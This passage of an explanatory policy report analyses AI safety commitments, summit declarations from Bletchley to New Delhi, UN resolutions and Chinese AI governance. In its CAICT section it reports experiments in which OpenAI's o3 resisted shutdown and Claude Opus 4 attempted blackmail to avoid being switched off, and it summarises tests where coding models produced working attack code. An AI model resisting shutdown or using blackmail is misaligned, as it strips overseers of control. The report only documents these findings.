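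A correlation between the two promises' scores uses all 16 companies. It runs from −1, where a high score on one promise always goes with a proportionally low score on the other, to +1, where the two rise together. Each promise is worth up to three points, and the average company earned 1.06 on each. The calculation multiplies each company's distance from the average on one promise by its distance on the other. IBM is 0.94 points above average on great challenges and 1.06 below on red-teaming, so its product is about −1.0. The product is −2.1 for Anthropic, +1.8 for OpenAI and +1.1 for Apple.

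The 16 products add up to +1.9. The largest possible total, given how widely the scores vary, is 13.6, so the correlation is 1.9 divided by 13.6, or +0.14. This is very weak, and substitution would produce a negative correlation. The correlation for weight security is similar, at +0.18 with Palantir's three points and +0.24 without them. For third-party reporting, it is +0.23.

The result depends a lot on which companies are in the group, so it isn't enough to conclude that the eighth commitment is harmless. Leaving out Anthropic alone raises the correlation between great challenges and red-teaming from +0.14 to +0.37.

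A bigger problem is that large developers have more projects of every kind and more people to write about them, so they tend to score well on both promises. This pushes the correlation up even if every company is substituting one promise for the other. Six of the 16 companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Their overall scores averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

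One way to reduce this effect is to calculate the correlation separately for members and other companies. It is −0.27 among the six members and −0.20 among the ten other companies. Both are now negative, as substitution predicts. But without Anthropic, the correlation among the remaining five members is +0.53.

So the scores neither show substitution nor rule it out. Even with all 16 companies, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, and with fewer companies it would need to be stronger. A strong negative correlation could also arise without substitution, because a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models has less to red-team but can still have plenty of climate projects to announce.

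### Why the scores can't show spending

A yes/no score doesn't measure how much a company does to meet a commitment. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on red-teaming and $10 million on medical AI, and documents both. If it raises the medical budget to $300 million, its scores stay the same. If it also cuts red-teaming to $1 million, it may well keep its red-teaming points too, as long as it still publishes something about its tests. A critic of the eighth commitment would worry about exactly this shift in spending.

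Scores of how well companies keep these pledges can miss actions that go against a promise. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step because the White House had never defined what would be enough.

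A low score is just as hard to interpret. Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish anything about their own conduct, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publicising it. This applies to Anthropic's zero for research on great challenges and IBM's zero for red-teaming. Silence about weight security can be sensible, because describing the defences in detail might help a thief. Wang and colleagues see less reason, apart from commercial interests, to keep quiet about research on great challenges.

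The scores also cover a single moment, so they can't show whether a company's red-teaming shrank after it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show whether they changed anything as a result. The White House commitments and the G7 and Seoul texts don't require companies to publish what they spend. The outside auditors in the 2026 accord should see more than the public does, but their job is to check whether the controls work, and they report to a committee of the company's own board.

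## The AI summits and the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

Alongside the company commitments at Seoul, governments issued a declaration, one of four that came out of AI summits between 2023 and 2026. Over the series, the focus moved away from AI safety, mostly towards promoting AI. Critics often describe the shift as one towards using AI for good causes. The declarations barely mention using AI for safety, although it did come up at events around them.

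Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, including the United States and China. In Seoul, in May 2024, ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration, without China. In Paris, in February 2025, 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Both returned for the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India lists 89 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration, including China and Russia.

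The hosts also changed the name each time, from AI Safety Summit to AI Seoul Summit, AI Action Summit and AI Impact Summit.

### Sorting the promises

The table sorts the operative clauses of four texts: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), both as published by the UK government; the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada; and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

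An operative clause here is a sentence in which the signatories promise, support or take note of some action. Each bullet in a list of priorities or actions counts as a separate clause, and a sentence that begins "This includes" counts as part of the sentence before it. Statements of fact, expressions of concern and plans for the next meeting don't count.

| Declaration | Safety of AI | Of which frontier AI | AI for safety | Overlap work | AI promotion | Mixed or general | Total |
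|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Paris, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 16 |

Doubtful clauses are classified by the action the signatories support, so the word "safe" before "AI" isn't enough to make a clause count as safety of AI. A clause counts as AI for safety only if it is mainly about using AI against a danger that doesn't come from AI. Clauses that combine several classes, or that support cooperation on AI governance without a particular aim, count as "mixed or general". So do clauses on AI's energy use, because that harm comes from AI but not from malfunction, misuse or loss of control.

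Safety of AI falls from 71% of the clauses at Bletchley to 31% at Seoul, 19% in Paris and 13% in New Delhi. But 24 of the 62 clauses are mixed or general, and another reader could sort some of them differently. Seoul has nine of these, so its share could be anything from 31% to 100%. The drop between Bletchley and New Delhi is much more certain. Even if all three of New Delhi's mixed clauses were about safety of AI, its share would be only 31%, less than half of Bletchley's.

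Counting clauses also gives a vague wish the same weight as a plan. At Bletchley, governments agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encouraged those developers to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities, and resolved to support a network of research on frontier AI safety. These clauses are fairly specific for a diplomatic text, whereas the single clause on promotion only welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity.

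The Seoul leaders' declaration is harder to interpret because it repeatedly groups three goals. It names safety, innovation and inclusivity together in three of its nine paragraphs, and calls for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI ecosystems in two more. Such a list can blur a distinction, although here the goals keep their separate names. The declaration also leaves out much of what governments did about safety that week. Its annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is about safety research. Ministers issued another statement on the second day, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published. Its "Safety" section covers risks from both current and frontier models. Counting all three texts would give a higher figure for Seoul.

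In Paris, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their statement no longer used the word "frontier", and the only risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

The words "risk" and "safety" were also gone by New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks", while in New Delhi they called it "important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects". The two New Delhi clauses about the safety of AI support security in AI systems and the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools and best practices.

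### Why promotion is a different turn

None of the four declarations has a clause mainly about using AI against a danger that comes from something other than AI. Two clauses come closest, but both also cover AI safety. At Bletchley, governments affirmed the need for safe development and for good uses of AI, with examples including health, food security and climate. At Seoul, they called for cooperation on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity to address "the world's greatest challenges", a phrase also used in the company pledges, but gave no examples.

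The Paris and New Delhi summits replaced safety of AI mostly with support for access and adoption. The Paris statement announces an incubator for public interest AI and lists making innovation thrive as a priority. In New Delhi, governments took note of a charter on spreading AI resources, a platform for copying successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on workforce training. All of these measures might do a lot of good, but nobody presents them as protection against any risk.

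The two turns differ in how easily each could be mistaken for work on AI safety, and critics who treat them as one miss this. If a summit had filled its safety chapter with flood forecasting, delegates could have believed that they had dealt with AI safety. They would be much less likely to believe that after an agreement on retraining workers. The hosts of the later summits openly changed the subject by taking "safety" out of the title and writing about other things. Frontier model risks may well have lost attention at these summits, but the declarations give little reason to think that the cause was confusion between using AI to manage risks and managing the risks of AI. Other explanations, such as changes of government and competition for investment, need evidence from outside the texts.

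The money announced around the summits was also meant to promote AI, on a scale no flood agency could match. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and that Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European fund.

The wording is still muddled in small ways. The Paris statement has a paragraph on advancing "Trust and Safety", which is also what online platforms call their content moderation departments. That paragraph moves directly from cooperation on AI safety to information integrity. New Delhi's section on "resilience" is mainly about AI systems that use less energy and has almost nothing to do with society's ability to withstand harm, so a researcher searching the declarations for "resilience" would have to exclude it.

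### Is ROOST safety of AI?

At the Paris summit, AI for safety appeared only in what organisations announced. The best example, which the Paris statement doesn't mention, is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched at the summit on 10 February 2025.

ROOST's backers include Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. According to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025), they raised more than $27 million for free, open-source tools that use AI to identify, review and report child sexual abuse material. ROOST's own figure, given by François in *Launching ROOST*, is $28 million.

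A platform can find known images without a trained model by comparing their digital fingerprints with those on a list. A new image has no fingerprint on the list, so a model has to estimate what the picture shows. Moderators then review what the model has flagged, and the platform reports the abuse. Large companies built systems like this for themselves years ago. Small ones often can't afford to, and ROOST wants to fill that gap.

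By the two-question test, ROOST's launch is AI for safety, because people abused children and shared images of the abuse long before AI could generate such images, and AI is the tool that finds them. When an offender makes an image with AI, using the same detector to find it is overlap work. Nobody could divide ROOST's budget between the two kinds of work, because the detector has to examine each image before anyone knows where it came from. The rule for such cases is to go by the threat the funder names. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a founding partner of ROOST, spoke of "online child safety", so the launch still belongs under AI for safety.

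Coverage of the ROOST launch differed on whether it concerned AI safety or online safety. Malay Mail (2025) opened its report by describing a foundation that would provide "safety tools for artificial intelligence", then quoted ROOST's statement about digital safety and children. Mozilla's blog post *ROOST* has the subtitle "Open source AI safety for everyone". Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*, by a journalist who has long covered content moderation, more accurately describes the launch as an effort to improve trust and safety on platforms.

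This is blurring by heading, because a reader who saw only Mozilla's subtitle could think that the summit had produced a new organisation for testing AI models. But Mozilla had a reason for its wording, since its post is about start-ups, non-profits and governments that want to use AI responsibly and lack basic safety tools. A filter that catches abuse in a chat room can also check a chatbot's output, and ROOST offered its tools to both developers and platforms from the start.

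It has since moved further in that direction. In June 2026 it announced a partnership on open-source AI safety with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. A month later, the two released an early version of a model that stops chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves (Mila, 2026). This is overlap work because it uses one AI model to protect people from another. The title "AI safety" fits this project much better than it fitted the launch.

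Neither project addresses frontier model risks. A chatbot doesn't need to be especially capable to say something terrible to a suicidal teenager, and filtering such messages wouldn't show whether the newest model can plan a cyberattack.

There is little evidence that ROOST took money from work on managing the risks of AI. Roblox and Discord run services with many young users and seem unlikely to have paid for testing models for weapons risks instead. Google and OpenAI could have, but nothing in the accounts of the launch suggests that they, or any government, cut back on model testing because they thought ROOST covered it. ROOST's funding was also tiny compared with the investments that politicians announced the same week.

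### The United Nations' definition of safe AI

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) blurs using AI to manage risks with managing the risks of AI more clearly than any other intergovernmental text from this period. Fifty-five sponsors, including the United States, tabled the resolution, which covers only non-military AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit.

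The problem is in the preamble, which defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems by a list of qualities. Most are what one would expect, such as reliable, explainable and privacy preserving, but the list also includes "inclusive" and "sustainable development oriented". Taken literally, this definition excludes a well-tested program for designing perfume, because the program isn't oriented towards sustainable development.

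The definition matters because the rest of the text relies heavily on the phrase. Governments resolve to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems to speed up progress on the UN's 17 development goals. They also stress that the standard for such systems should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation. An official could cite that passage to support either model testing or a new data centre.

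The resolution's details are clearer than its definition. It has 13 operative paragraphs, two of which contain long lists. All seven items in the fourth paragraph concern AI promotion, such as technology transfer and more money for research in developing countries. The sixth has 17 items, and at least eight plainly concern the safety of AI. These include testing for risks before deployment, ways for outsiders to report flaws, security for AI systems, labels for AI-generated content and human oversight of automated decisions. Several of them resemble the White House commitments of 2023.

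The resolution doesn't mention frontier models. The nearest reference is to "advanced artificial intelligence systems", at the end of an item on sharing information. The resolution's key term mixes the safety of AI with its promotion, though its lists mostly keep the two apart. It offers little to anyone concerned mainly with the most capable models. It would be unfair to blame the drafters for diverting attention from those models, since the UN had never given them much. The Assembly took up AI under an agenda item on development conferences.

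### Geneva, July 2026

Two years later, the UN gave all governments a place to discuss AI together. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the AI for Good summit ran there from 7 to 10 July. The two events had different subjects, though they are easy to confuse.

Another General Assembly resolution established the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. The organisers divided the plenaries into four themes: opportunities and implications; the gap in access between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and oversight. This programme separates the subjects well, as the chapters of the FAA's roadmap do, so a delegate could discuss computing power for Africa without having to present it as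 a safety issue.

AI for Good, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, is the main venue for AI for safety in this diplomacy. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* lists demonstrations in healthcare, education, food security, disaster risk reduction and misinformation. The disaster tools are AI for safety, as are many of the healthcare and food security tools. The education tools are promotion. Detecting false stories is AI for safety if people wrote them, but if a model wrote them, it also manages a risk of AI and so falls in the overlap.

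The programme also covered the safety of AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) mentions sessions on the security of AI agents and on testing and benchmarking, including a workshop on 8 July. The same day, a new commission of about 44 heads of state, company executives and UN officials held its first meeting and made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. All of these activities shared the title "AI for Good", which doesn't imply that AI is safe.

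The UN blurred the distinction in the consultations before the Dialogue, probably without meaning to. Over six months it collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The ranking doesn't show how much of this apparent support for safety of AI was for work on frontier model risks. Someone who submitted a paper on deepfakes of schoolchildren and someone who submitted one on loss of control could both have ranked safety first. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also emphasized children when he opened the Dialogue with a call to put safety first, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

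### The case for the wider agenda

Governments that wanted a broader agenda had good reasons, one of which was wider participation. Rules for a technology that affects everyone have a stronger claim to legitimacy if more than a handful of rich countries write them. Three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) took part at Bletchley, and none joined the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Seven signed in Paris and 12 in New Delhi.

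Those countries also have little computing power. According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented its first report at the Dialogue, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. To a health minister whose country has almost none, AI that helps a nurse read an X-ray may seem more urgent than a summit on the dangers of machines that only two countries can build.

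*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, makes the more practical argument that the UN could get commitments on access to AI and the ability to govern it. It finds that this was the recurring theme in the statements delegations made in Geneva, and that they had no shared starting point in human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, didn't mention human rights.

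Capacity also affects safety, because a government with no one who can test a model has to take the developer's word for what the model does. In the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs call for countries to build capacity and not only gain access. Some of what looks like AI promotion in a declaration would therefore serve the safety of AI if the money trained evaluators and regulators, but not if it bought chatbot subscriptions. The New Delhi text supports training for public officials but doesn't specify whether they would learn to evaluate and regulate AI or only get access to chatbots.

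The American computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to the Bletchley summit's approach on other grounds, arguing that safety depends on how people apply a technology, not on the technology itself. On this view, governments were wrong to focus the summit on frontier models and should have dealt with harmful applications, such as fake pornography, one at a time.

This works well for a system with one job, such as ACAS X. But if a general-purpose model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, that ability is available through any application whose safeguards fail. Regulators can act against the harmful use, but in this case they would prefer to act before it happens.

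Frontier model risks also threaten lower-income countries. An engineered disease would spread to places with few hospitals, and an attack on banking software could reach countries that had no say in how the model behind it was built. It is therefore a mistake to present the choice as one between these countries' priorities and frontier safety. Their priorities may still be right, since a real but remote risk can come second to malaria.

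### Did frontier model risks lose their only forum?

Critics on the other side complain that the wider agenda pushed out the narrower one. RUSI wrote of the Paris summit, "Discussions of risk were not so much deprioritised as excised." Organisations presenting on security threats or company safety frameworks had to hire hotel rooms around the city. The International AI Safety Report, which had grown out of the Bletchley summit, was discussed in a back room.

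RUSI also observes that present-day harms got little discussion at the Paris summit. Investment drew attention away from both these harms and speculative dangers, which counts against the view that the summit replaced speculative dangers with real ones. This is also a further reason to doubt that AI for safety displaced frontier model risks there.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit agreement for very different reasons. Britain wanted more practical clarity about global governance and thought the text failed to address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. Only Britain's refusal comes close to a safety protest, and a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which has even less about frontier models.

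The G7 had its own process on AI, and in June 2026 it brought the heads of several frontier companies to a working lunch at its summit in Évian. The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI in September 2026. The claim that the summits were the only forum is therefore too strong. However, EJIL: Talk! found that the statements in Geneva contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security, which supports part of the complaint.

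Of the four summit declarations, only Bletchley's has both American and Chinese support and a commitment to act on frontier AI risk. China wasn't part of the leaders' text at Seoul, the United States didn't sign in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration, which both countries endorsed, left out frontier AI risk. This is a serious gap because the two countries have most of the computing power.

The value of the Bletchley summit is debatable. Governments there promised research, cooperation and further meetings, but set no limit on any model. Later summits might also have achieved little on the risks of AI, but their hosts would have had to keep the subject on the agenda for anyone to find out.

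### What survived

The International AI Safety Report continued despite its treatment in Paris, and a new edition appeared in 2026. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed meeting in July 2026 at which policy specialists credited it and the UN panel's report with helping different forums converge on a common set of risks. Participants also said that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. The remarks were anonymous, and nobody at the meeting seems to have tested them, but they suggest that the safety report reaches officials whom the summit declarations no longer reach.

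The UN panel covers some of the same topics, and one of its two chairs, Yoshua Bengio, also leads the International AI Safety Report. The panel's first report warns that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lag behind. The chairs decided not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue that receives its reports has a mandate for only one more session, scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

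The network of government institutes that test advanced models has also survived. At Seoul, leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes and promised to encourage networks between them. The resulting group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the summits, it dropped "safety" from its name, but the new name still describes the safety of AI, since measuring what a model can do is how one finds out whether it is dangerous. To judge whether the work has grown, one would need to know how many people do the testing and what they are allowed to see, which the name doesn't show.

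The most direct successor to Bletchley came on 9 November 2026, when Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting text, the Paris Call, is almost entirely about frontier models. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories make three main commitments:

- Policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control.
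- Everyone involved will take responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose what their models can do and keep a means of shutting them down, including during training and internal use.
- Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential way to report concerns.

All three concern the safety of AI. The opening paragraphs praise the benefits of AI and the Call's ambition is "safe adoption", but it does not promise to use AI against climate change or disease. That omission is notable because such language had spread from one document to the next for three years. Unlike the earlier declarations, the Call also addresses the risk that people can strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights. Developers acknowledge that risk but don't promise any particular remedy.

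Under the Paris Call, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. They also commit to comply strictly with the standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this commitment has no effect in a country without such standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak, and points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The Seoul company commitments went further on risk limits by requiring each company to set its own thresholds.

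The Paris call has few signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies on the day of the declaration. By the next day, the Dutch list had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine governments, and had dropped the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither did the United States or China, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

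The New Delhi text got almost ten times as many endorsers as the Paris Call, but it contains nothing about frontier models. Bletchley showed that governments can combine broad support with a focus on frontier AI. Its declaration had eight clauses on the subject, and the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. It is unclear whether the Paris Call can grow to Bletchley's size. The call was still open to new endorsements when Canada published it, but the signatories agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

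## Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law and the word anquan

The summit declarations and company pledges are voluntary, but China has written a similar mixture into law. Article 20 of its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, supports AI research and computing, calls for oversight of AI's risks, and backs the use of AI in cyber defence.

### Article 20 clause by clause

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the article in October 2025, when it revised the law for the first time. Two English summaries together cover its contents: the Library of Congress's *China* and one in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI.

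| What the state undertakes to do | Is AI the source of the danger? | Is AI the tool of protection? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support basic AI research, algorithms and other key technologies | No | No | AI promotion |
| Support training data, computing power and other infrastructure | No | No | AI promotion |
| Improve ethics guidelines for AI | Yes | No | Safety of AI |
| Strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight | Yes | No | Safety of AI |
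| Encourage the use of AI and other new technologies in cybersecurity | Only if attackers use AI | Yes | AI for safety or overlap work |

Article 20 covers several subjects but mostly keeps them distinct. Each promise has its own wording, so no reader would mistake computing power for oversight. The chapter heading, on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, fits less well, because a new data centre for training models doesn't make any network safer.

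English summaries can give a more muddled picture. The Library of Congress summary leaves out the ethics guidelines and the oversight, so its readers would think the article was only about promoting AI and using it for defence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions both sides in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, which describes support for using AI to strengthen cybersecurity and for improving "the security of AI programs themselves". But improving AI's security is narrower than overseeing its risks, since a program can be secure against hackers and still give dangerous advice.

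Article 20 doesn't oblige AI developers to do anything new, as *AI Safety in China* points out. It also doesn't address any specific danger, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. A company that released a model without checking whether it could write malware wouldn't break Article 20. The same amendment does contain enforceable rules elsewhere, such as a maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million), ten times the old limit, for critical infrastructure operators whose security failures have especially grave consequences.

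China's binding rules on AI are in other texts. Companies must file their chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, before launch. A separate regulation bans services that offer minors a virtual partner, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

### Does one word cause the confusion?

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. It appears in the terms for AI safety (*rengong zhineng anquan*), cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). Translators therefore have to choose between the two English words, and their choices differ.

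In September 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a document officially titled *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in English. Two days later, China Daily (2024) described it as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, avoids choosing between the two words by writing "safety/security", as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An industry pledge from July 2025 has a single *anquan* in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English one, which is reproduced in IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025).

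All this makes it hard to tell whether a Chinese text is about accidents or attacks. Whether AI is the danger or the protection is a separate question, as it is in English, and the word doesn't necessarily obscure the answer.

*Anquan* doesn't seem to cause that second confusion, because English texts often show it too, even though English has separate words for safety and security. The companies at Seoul, for example, listed building AI to help address great challenges among their frontier safety practices. Chinese writers also have an easy way to distinguish the two activities. They write that AI "empowers" security when they mean using AI for safety.

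The phrase "AI safety" is ambiguous in both English and Chinese for a simpler reason. It puts two nouns side by side with nothing to show how they are related. English speakers have to rely on what they already know about fires and seat belts to understand that "fire safety" means protection from fires and "seat-belt safety" means protection by seat belts.

The word makes Chinese AI safety research harder to count, because a search of research grants for "AI" and *anquan* would return model testing, network defence and national security projects together. It would probably mix even more kinds of work than an English search for "AI safety". The word may also make it seem natural for a cybersecurity committee to write China's AI safety standards. But NIST also covers AI in its cybersecurity guidance, so the two fields can overlap without a shared word.

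### From the 2018 white paper to the 2025 report

In 2018 CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a white paper on AI *anquan*, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders as "AI security". The paper defines AI security to include reducing the risks of AI, "promoting the deep application of AI" in cybersecurity and public safety, and building a system to manage AI security. This is the clearest case in China of blurring managing the risks of AI with using AI to manage risks, because under this definition buying more face-recognition cameras for the police counts as progress on AI security.

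CAICT's white paper does distinguish the activities, though, with separate headings for the security risks of AI and the security applications of AI. The risks include tampered training data, unexplainable algorithms and unemployment. The applications are network protection, data management, censorship, "smart security", financial risk control and the monitoring of public opinion. Only the part on management combines them, with the aims of controlling the risks and promoting the applications.

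Intrusion detection is plainly AI for safety. Censorship and opinion monitoring have the same structure, since the state treats what people write online as the danger and AI as the protection. But the two-question test only identifies where the supposed danger comes from, and someone who thinks citizens should be free to criticise their government wouldn't call censorship or opinion monitoring safety.

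In the same white paper that put both activities under one name, CAICT also observed that research on AI security lagged behind research on applications. It called for more investment in attack and defence technology for AI systems.

CAICT's later work focuses much more on the dangers of AI. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a research report on AI safety governance that came out in January 2026, organises its advice by the stages of developing, deploying and running a model. CAICT reports that in its own tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images did so in more than 30%. The report also discusses experiments in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail to avoid being switched off in 84% of runs.

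AI for safety comes in mainly near the end, where the report covers five industries. The telecoms section has the heading "using technology to govern technology" and introduces four practices as ways to strengthen cybersecurity with AI:

- China Unicom uses AI to classify sensitive data and intercept leaks.
- China Mobile's Fujian branch combines large and small models to analyse security alerts.
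- The same branch has a system that answers staff questions about threats and security law.
- China Unicom checks its own AI applications for data leaks, misuse of permissions and flawed algorithms, from deployment to retirement.

The last of these concerns the safety of AI, but CAICT lists it under a heading about using AI, the same mistake that the FAA made in its research timetable. In the finance section, CAICT makes the opposite mistake. Under measures to reduce algorithmic bias, it gives the example of a bank that trained a model to assess companies' credit risk. That model protects the bank against borrowers who can't repay, and CAICT doesn't explain how it would make lending fairer. Both mistakes are easy to spot because CAICT describes each project.

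### The governance framework

TC260's framework is about the dangers of AI from the start. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the first version sorted risks into three types:

- Inherent risks come from the technology, such as biased training data.
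- Application risks come from how people use it, such as deepfakes or help with nuclear and biochemical weapons.
- Derivative risks are wider effects, from lost jobs to an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

Version 2.0 kept the three types and added more than 30 detailed measures for different stages of a system's life. They include checks on third-party tools and a way to return to an earlier version of a model. Other technical measures include watermarks and kill switches. Nearly all of these measures concern the safety of AI, which the framework separates from the use of AI in security better than the 2018 white paper did.

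TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists 17 inherent risks. Sixteen, such as hallucinations, poisoned data and stolen weights, concern AI systems and the data, software and hardware behind them. The last is that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services.

A chip shortage endangers China's AI industry, but the danger doesn't come from AI. The natural response is to make more chips in China, which promotes AI. This blurs AI promotion with safety, although it doesn't involve using AI for safety. Someone who counted chip factories as a safety measure could cite the framework in support.

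None of the versions is binding law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that companies should treat version 3.0 as guidance, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick (Hangzhou Net, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company that ignores the framework may therefore have to explain itself to regulators even if it has broken no rule.

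### What "safety" tests measure

A Chinese chatbot must pass a partly political test before launch. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes a CAC standard, effective 1 November 2025, that requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A sample set, partly from a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

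To see the effect, the group asked three approved chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some but added official initiatives. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 report that found that political requirements are increasingly built into the technical standards for generative AI.

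Controlling the model's answers is safety of AI by the two-question test, because the supposed harm comes from what the model writes. The disagreement is over what counts as harm, so this isn't another case of blurring. When the state uses AI to censor what citizens write, as in the 2018 white paper, it has the same political goal, but on its own account that is AI for safety.

Content control matters here mainly because it makes a "safe" rating uninformative about frontier risks. A model could refuse every question about Taiwan and still help someone break into a hospital's network. CAICT found this kind of cyber risk when it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. According to *AI Safety in China*, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. CAICT rated nine models medium risk and two high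 risk. The tested models weren't necessarily the ones behind the three chatbots, but they came from the same companies.

The scope of CAICT's tests has widened and narrowed. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as power-seeking, but the published results for 2025 dealt only with hallucinations and coding. Version 2.0, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *AI Safety in China* notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest.

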